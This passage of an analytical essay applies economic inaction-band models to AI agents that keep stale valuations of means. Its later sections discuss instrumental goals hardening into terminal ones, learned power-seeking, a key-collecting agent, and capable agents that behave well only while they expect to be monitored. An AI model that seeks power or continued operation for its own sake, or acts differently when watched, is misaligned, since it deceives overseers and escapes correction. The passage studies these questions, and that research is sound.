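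The evidence on whether language models also let sunk costs influence their choices is mixed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in twelve versions that varied the subject, the model's assigned persona and whether the text named the effect, with 160 responses per version. The money already spent made no difference to the model's choices in nine versions and changed them by less than two percentage points in the other three. The paper also cites a set of bias tests on eight models that found negligible effects. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the question mentioned sunk costs, even though the expected value favoured stopping.

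These studies used different models and different wording, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. A null result on a written question is also weak evidence about an agent in the middle of a long task, because a model answering a question about an imaginary project has made no earlier choice to defend, and defending an earlier choice is one of the explanations researchers give for people's behavior. The fund agents in the experiments of Arike and colleagues did have a record of their own purchases. Testing whether the size of those purchases affected their reluctance to sell would require varying what each agent had paid while keeping everything else the same.

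### How big must a change be?

To find an inaction band, an experimenter has to vary the size of a change and record how often the agent revises. Gagliardone and colleagues could do this for Belgian manufacturers because they observed thousands of gaps of every size. None of the experiments on language-model agents described here did this.

Zhu and colleagues come close to measuring how much error an agent tolerates, but they varied the kind of fault and not its size. Yuan and colleagues cancelled one, two or three bookings, but they always asked for a revision, so the agent never had to decide whether revising was worthwhile. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the temporary phase, which changes how much history the agent has and not how wrong its holdings are. Zheng and Goel's agents have a band of sorts because their designers set a threshold, but that threshold doesn't show how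 much error a language model would tolerate if left to itself.

The missing experiment would be simple to run for a stored valuation. Many copies of the delivery agent would start with the same record and the same 100 in memory. Each would then see delivery figures that imply a worth of 98, 90, 75 or 50. The share of copies that changed the 100 at each level would estimate the adjustment hazard. If that share stayed near zero and then jumped as the error grew, the agent would have a trigger. If it rose gradually, the agent would resemble Woodford's inattentive firm. If it stayed flat, the size of the error would not affect when the agent revised.

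## How wrong could a cached valuation become?

The menu-cost model implies a maximum error in a stored figure if several assumptions hold. To judge whether an AI agent could meet them, we first have to match each quantity in the models to something in the agent. The matching below and the error limits that follow from it are inferences from the economics.

| Quantity in the models | Counterpart in an AI agent | How a developer could estimate it |
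|---|---|---|
| Volatility, σ | How fast the usefulness of the means changes | From the gaps that past looks found |
| Stakes, B | What the user loses when the agent acts on a wrong figure | By comparing decisions made with an old and a fresh figure |
| Revision cost, ψ | Computing a new figure, redoing whatever depends on it, getting approval | From computing logs, plus a guess at the burden on other people |
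| Observation cost, φ | Searches, tool calls and reading to learn the current facts | From computing logs |

An agent can estimate σ by recording the gap it finds at each look. It divides each squared gap by the number of weeks since the previous look, averages the results, and takes the square root. Gaps of 8 after four weeks and 15 after nine weeks give 16 and 25, so σ is about 4.5.

Stakes are harder to measure because the agent sees only what happened under the figure it used. Tewari faces a similar difficulty in his theory of plan repair and suggests occasional paired audits, in which a developer tries both responses on the same disruption. For the warehouse, a developer could replay a few past weeks in a simulator, once with the stored figure of 100 and once with a fresh one.

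The effort a revision takes depends on who else relies on the figure. Tewari notes that approval often takes a fixed amount of effort for any revision, plus an amount that grows with the number of changes. The fixed part works like a menu cost, so the agent should let small errors add up before it asks a manager to reread the whole stock plan.

An agent's ordinary work also gives it evidence that a stored figure is wrong, such as a failed tool call or a week of deliveries that goes worse than the figure implied. Suppose this work gives the agent a rough reading of the warehouse's worth every week, right on average but typically off by 30. One such reading is no reason to change the stored 100. But if the agent combines each new reading with its old estimate in the best proportions (a Kalman filter), its typical error settles at about 12, however long it goes without a proper look. Without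 the readings, the typical error would be 36 after a year and still growing. With readings that were typically off by 5, it would settle at about 4.

A poor signal is therefore very useful, but only if the agent compares it with the stored valuation. If the warehouse loses 1 a week in value, no week looks much worse than the one before, and an alarm that compares each week with recent weeks will probably stay silent all year. An alarm that compares each week with the stored 100 would have a gap of 52 to detect by the end of the year.

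### The ceiling and what removes it

In the best case, the agent sees its gap for free and the worth moves without jumps. The error in the warehouse figure then never exceeds 12.25, and the typical error is 5.

If a look costs 3, and the agent looks regularly and has the right σ, the gap has no upper limit, but very large gaps are rare. Over ten years, the agent should expect to find a gap of 25 or more about once. A company running a thousand such agents for ten years should expect one of them to find a gap as large as 42.

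Changing stakes do far more damage. The band widened to ±122 when B fell 10,000-fold, as it might if the company stopped using the warehouse for anything important. Suppose the worth has since risen to 222 but the agent still remembers 100. The company loses only 0.03 a week from that error. If the stakes then return to their old level, it loses 300 a week from the same error, a hundred times what it would lose at the old trigger.

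With σ at 5, the error would take 600 weeks on average to reach 122, the edge of the band. But even one quiet year leaves a typical error of 36, which loses 26 a week once the stakes return.

An agent that sees its gap for free can correct this at once if it also notices that its band is out of date. An agent that looks on a fixed schedule may not. At the low stakes, the best interval between looks was 346 weeks. If the stakes return to their earlier level after a year and the agent keeps to its schedule, the company loses about 29,000 on average before the next look, although looking sooner would have cost only 3. The agent can avoid nearly all of this loss by looking again whenever it is about to use an old figure for something more important than before. To do this, it only has to record what the figure was for, and it doesn't need to know the gap.

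Jumps also break the ceiling, but less severely. If the warehouse's largest customer moves out overnight and the worth falls from 100 to 30, the gap goes straight past the trigger to 70. The agent with free sight resets immediately, so the error is large but brief. The agent on a clock keeps the error for 1.7 weeks on average, with a loss of 98 a week. Free signals detect jumps better than other changes, because a fall of 70 stands out even when readings are typically off by 30.

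### Errors that produce no evidence

An agent that undervalues a means won't use it, so nothing happens that could contradict the valuation. Overvaluing a means is easier to detect, because the agent will use it and the disappointing result will signal the error without a separate check.

Suppose the agent rejected a second site a year ago because it was worth only 50, and has since used a warehouse that is reliably worth 60. If the second site's worth also wanders by 5 a week, it now has a 39 per cent chance of being the better of the two. Looking again would gain the company about 10 a week on average, and so would recover its cost within days. But the agent's daily work won't prompt it to look, because it monitors only the site it uses, just as the robot Milou monitored only its own route.

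Over time this skews the errors toward underestimates, because the agent corrects its overestimates as it runs into them, while its underestimates persist among the options it no longer tries. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the problem of exploration and usually address it by having the agent occasionally try options that seem inferior. With stored valuations, it might take less effort to let the uncertainty of unused ones grow with age, so that an option the agent wrote off long ago eventually becomes worth re-examining.

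A revision can also fail to correct the error, because the agent computes the new figure from other stored figures. Suppose the 100 came from multiplying 50 pallets by a saving of 2 per pallet. The warehouse now holds 60 pallets, but each saves only 1.6, so the warehouse is worth 96 and the stored 100 is only 4 too high. The agent recounts the pallets, reuses the old saving of 2, and arrives at 120. Its error has grown from 4 to 24, even though its records show that the figure was revised today.

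In the economic models, one look reveals the gap exactly. But an agent's new figure can be wrong too, so the ceiling applies at best to the difference between the stored figure and the one the agent would compute now. Errors can also compound. If an agent multiplies three stored figures, each within a band of 12.25 per cent, the product can be up to 41 per cent too high. If the three errors are independent and each is typically 5 per cent, the product is typically off by about 9 per cent. But figures that share an outdated forecast will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

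### A trigger from training

Several agents in the previous section learned from experience when to revise, or used a threshold their designers had set in advance. Either way, the trigger suits the conditions it was developed for. Volatility may be different in deployment, as with the agents that believed σ was 5, and so may the stakes. Suppose training taught the delivery agent to act at a gap of 12.25, and a wrong figure now loses the company a hundred times as much as it did in training. The error still never exceeds 12.25, but errors and revisions together cost about 50 a week. They would cost 10 with the best band for the new stakes, which is ±3.9.

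*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives two reasons to doubt that training an agent while it works would prevent stale valuations. The world keeps changing, and further training also changes the agent, which changes the situations it gets into. The paper cites an experiment in which an agent that was still learning chopped down all the trees before it learned to leave some to regrow, so it corrected its outdated valuation of chopping too late to save any.

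### When a means becomes an end

All these errors are distances from a target, and the target depends on an end, such as delivering on time, which the economic models hold fixed. The firm that Alvarez and colleagues describe always minimises the same kind of loss, and nothing that happens to it can make it value its price for its own sake. So the models can bound how far a stored valuation strays from what a means is worth for a given end, but not how far the end itself might change.

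Some AI safety researchers expect that kind of change. They distinguish *instrumental* goals, which an agent pursues because they lead to something else, from *intrinsic* or *terminal* goals, which it pursues for their own sake. They claim that training can turn instrumental goals into terminal ones.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why an ideal reasoner would not make this mistake. It assigns value only to outcomes and works out the best action from its beliefs about what leads to what, without using instrumental value. Real planners use instrumental value to save effort, for example by remembering that a car usually gets them to the shop. Yudkowsky calls it a "leaky abstraction" and says a planner sometimes has to throw away its cached value. In his example, a driver setting out to buy chocolate hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed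 the shop's stock. The driver puts the car keys away, because the keys, the car and the journey all lose their value together.

Yudkowsky treats an instrumental valuation as a cached valuation that should change whenever the beliefs behind it change. He says that people rarely get this wrong in daily life but often do in philosophical arguments.

Trained agents may be different, because training rewards actions without checking the reasons for them. Ngo and colleagues argue that an agent tends to learn the goals that most consistently go together with reward. Many tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They give a small-scale example of an agent learning the wrong goal, from an experiment by Langosco and others. The agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so every key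 was worth having. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it had no boxes for.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, makes a related argument about power in six premises. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining power, so training will repeatedly reinforce the systems for gaining it. The sixth premise is that there is a "decent chance" the reinforced circuits prioritize gaining power for the AI's own sake, as well as for the user's benefit. The first five premises are fairly easy to accept, so the argument depends on the sixth. A reader objected that instrumental desires can't go all the way down to individual circuits. By that reader's paraphrase, Turner replied that the agent as a whole desires power and the circuits have no desires.

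The five premises are also compatible with Yudkowsky's picture. An agent rewarded a thousand times in training for gaining power might have learned to want power for its own sake, or it might have learned that power is usually useful and would stop seeking it when it isn't. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, lists instrumental goals among those an advanced AI might end up with. It cites some support from AI experiments and human evolution, but gives the counterargument that the goals developers intended would also have earned a good deal of reward in training.

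### How a reward can contain someone's old estimate

The reward itself can also turn means into ends, and this has been proved, at least in a small example. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she chose them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream, but it will keep cooking vegetables if it concludes that she enjoys them.

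The formal example has three states. In the first, the agent earns nothing and waits for a chance to move on. The second state is the means, where the agent loses 1 per step and can move to the third. The third state gives a large prize once and returns the agent to the first. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the prize is 100. An agent that always moves on completes a cycle in about 102 steps and gains 99, or 0.97 per step.

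Now suppose that the training reward gives the agent 5 for each step in the second state instead of −1. The agent stays there forever, because staying earns 5 per step and the full cycle only about 1. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion between a state's reward and its *value*, meaning the future reward it leads to, produces this result if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. With the numbers above, a mixture of slightly more than 2 per cent value and the rest reward is enough.

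Such confusion is easy to produce, because developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, and people choose with the future in mind. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps with the future in mind, but the learning method treats their choices as based only on immediate reward, the learned reward equals the people's own estimate of value, apart from a constant. If people compare longer sequences of steps, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the rewarding state is hard to reach often and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they concede that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

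In terms of the economic models, the learned reward is itself a cached valuation. It contains someone's estimate of how useful a means was when they gave their answers. An agent that takes the reward as its end can't correct this estimate by observing the world more closely, because it uses the reward itself to measure value and so finds no gap between the estimate and the true value.

A similar difficulty affects any valuation stored in a neural network's weights. An agent can easily overwrite a note it keeps, but it normally can't change its weights after training. The revision cost is then in effect infinite and the inaction band is unbounded, unless something in the agent's instructions or records overrides the valuation. The key-collecting agent may have been in this position, so its behaviour doesn't establish that it wanted keys for their own sake.

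### Telling a stale means from an intrinsic goal

Behaviour in training can't settle whether an agent values a means for its own sake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that rival accounts of what will motivate AI systems all rest on the same justification, that an agent with any of the proposed motives would do well in training. The same problem arises inside an inaction band. Suppose one delivery agent remembers an outdated value of 100 for its warehouse, and another likes having warehouses. While the warehouse is really worth 95, both agents keep it and use it in the same way.

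They differ once the gap passes the trigger, because the first agent revises its figure and the second has nothing to revise. Ngo and colleagues include this difference in a note on their definition of a goal. If having a goal requires pursuing it consistently, even when it isn't useful for anything else, only terminal goals qualify. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 paper on intention, gives a causal version of the idea. It proves that an agent intentionally brings about an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from that outcome to something in its utility.

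An experimenter could test this by making the means useless for the agent's task and telling the agent so plainly, so that it needs no effort to find out. The experimenter also lets the agent drop the means without losing anything, as in the earlier test with the lease, so that no option is worth protecting. An agent with a stale valuation should then let the means go. If it keeps pursuing the means, the experimenter has a reason to suspect an intrinsic goal.

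A weak intrinsic goal could go unnoticed, since an agent might like having warehouses and still give up a worthless one. The goal is easier to detect if some copies of the agent start with a warehouse and others without one, and if the warehouse's usefulness varies in small steps. Suppose the warehouse costs 60 a week to run, and a small switching cost makes an ordinary agent take it when it is worth 66 a week and give it up when it is worth 54. Suppose a second kind of agent also values having a warehouse at 10 a week, apart from any effect on deliveries.

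| Agent, once told the true worth | Takes the warehouse at | Gives it up at |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about deliveries, switching is free | 60 | 60 |
| Cares only about deliveries, switching has a small cost | 66 | 54 |
| Also values having a warehouse, switching is free | 50 | 50 |
| Also values having a warehouse, switching has a small cost | 56 | 44 |

Reluctance to change pushes the two thresholds apart, while an intrinsic goal moves both in the same direction. If an agent takes the warehouse at 56 when it costs 60 to run, that suggests an intrinsic goal, because inertia can explain why an agent keeps something that loses money but not why it acquires it. This design follows from the economic models, but none of the experiments described here has used it.

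The nearest example is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, moved through a grid to a goal. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. Another version had the key but no door, so the key was useless. The model could see the entire grid at every step, so it could look again without extra effort. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key.

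The agent ignored a useless key most of the time, as it should if it treats the key as a means. The 17 per cent is harder to interpret. A language model may be drawn to a key because keys matter in most of the games it has read about, which would be an association learned in training and not a goal. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, one of them past a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Since passing the key did not lengthen the route, this result is weak evidence of what the model would give up for a key.

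### What the test can't settle

An agent can fail the test out of habit. Psychologists have long used a version of it on animals, reducing the value of a reward and watching whether the animal still works for it. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between goal-directed behaviour, which stops when the reward loses its appeal, as when an animal is no longer hungry and stops seeking food, and habitual behaviour, which after long training often continues because the animal has learned to respond to the situation without considering the value of the result. The fund agents that copied their own earlier purchases may have been doing something similar.

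An agent acting out of habit would also keep a useless means, even though it has neither a stale valuation nor an intrinsic goal. Changing how the agent gets the means might show whether it wants the means or is acting out of habit. If the usual way of leasing a warehouse disappeared, an agent that wanted one would look for another way, whereas a habitual agent would probably stop.

A false alarm can also occur when many plans depend on a figure. If hundreds of plans rest on the warehouse's 100, revising it means redoing them all. If that makes revision 10,000 times as much work, the band widens to ±122, and the agent could reasonably keep its 100 even for a worthless building. Letting the agent give up the warehouse for free doesn't remove this work, so the experimenter would also have to give it a fresh set of plans.

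The agent might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Ngo and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goals would act as its supervisors wish for as long as it expected them to penalise it for doing otherwise. For this reason, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built a benchmark of realistic, low-stakes office tasks on a computer. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, and the researchers vary how useful the shortcut is, how closely the agent is monitored and how clear the instructions are, among other things. The test needs the variation in usefulness, but the low stakes are a drawback, because when errors matter little, the band is wide and a merely stale valuation can survive a large change.

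Asking the agent doesn't avoid these problems. Yudkowsky recommends questions like "Would you do X if Y?" to trace where a value comes from, but he warns that misleading dilemmas can spoil them even when people ask them of themselves. Scoring single answers can fail to show whether a behaviour would outlast its usefulness. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo-3, uses a second model to rate from 0 to 1 how clearly a response shows unrequested intermediate goals such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. The rating instructions describe these goals as serving the assigned one, so a high score shows only that the behaviour is present.

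Safety researchers worry most about agents that want money, computing power or continued operation for their own sake, and this is also the hardest case to test. An experimenter can easily make a warehouse useless, but these resources help with almost any task, so their usefulness can hardly be pushed outside the band. One way to test for the problem is to use a task with a definite end. If an agent's whole job is to fetch a coffee, staying in operation has no further use once the coffee has arrived, and the experimenter can watch what the agent does next. If its goal has no end date, more resources will nearly always be of some use, and an agent that wants them for their own sake will keep behaving like one that needs them for its task.
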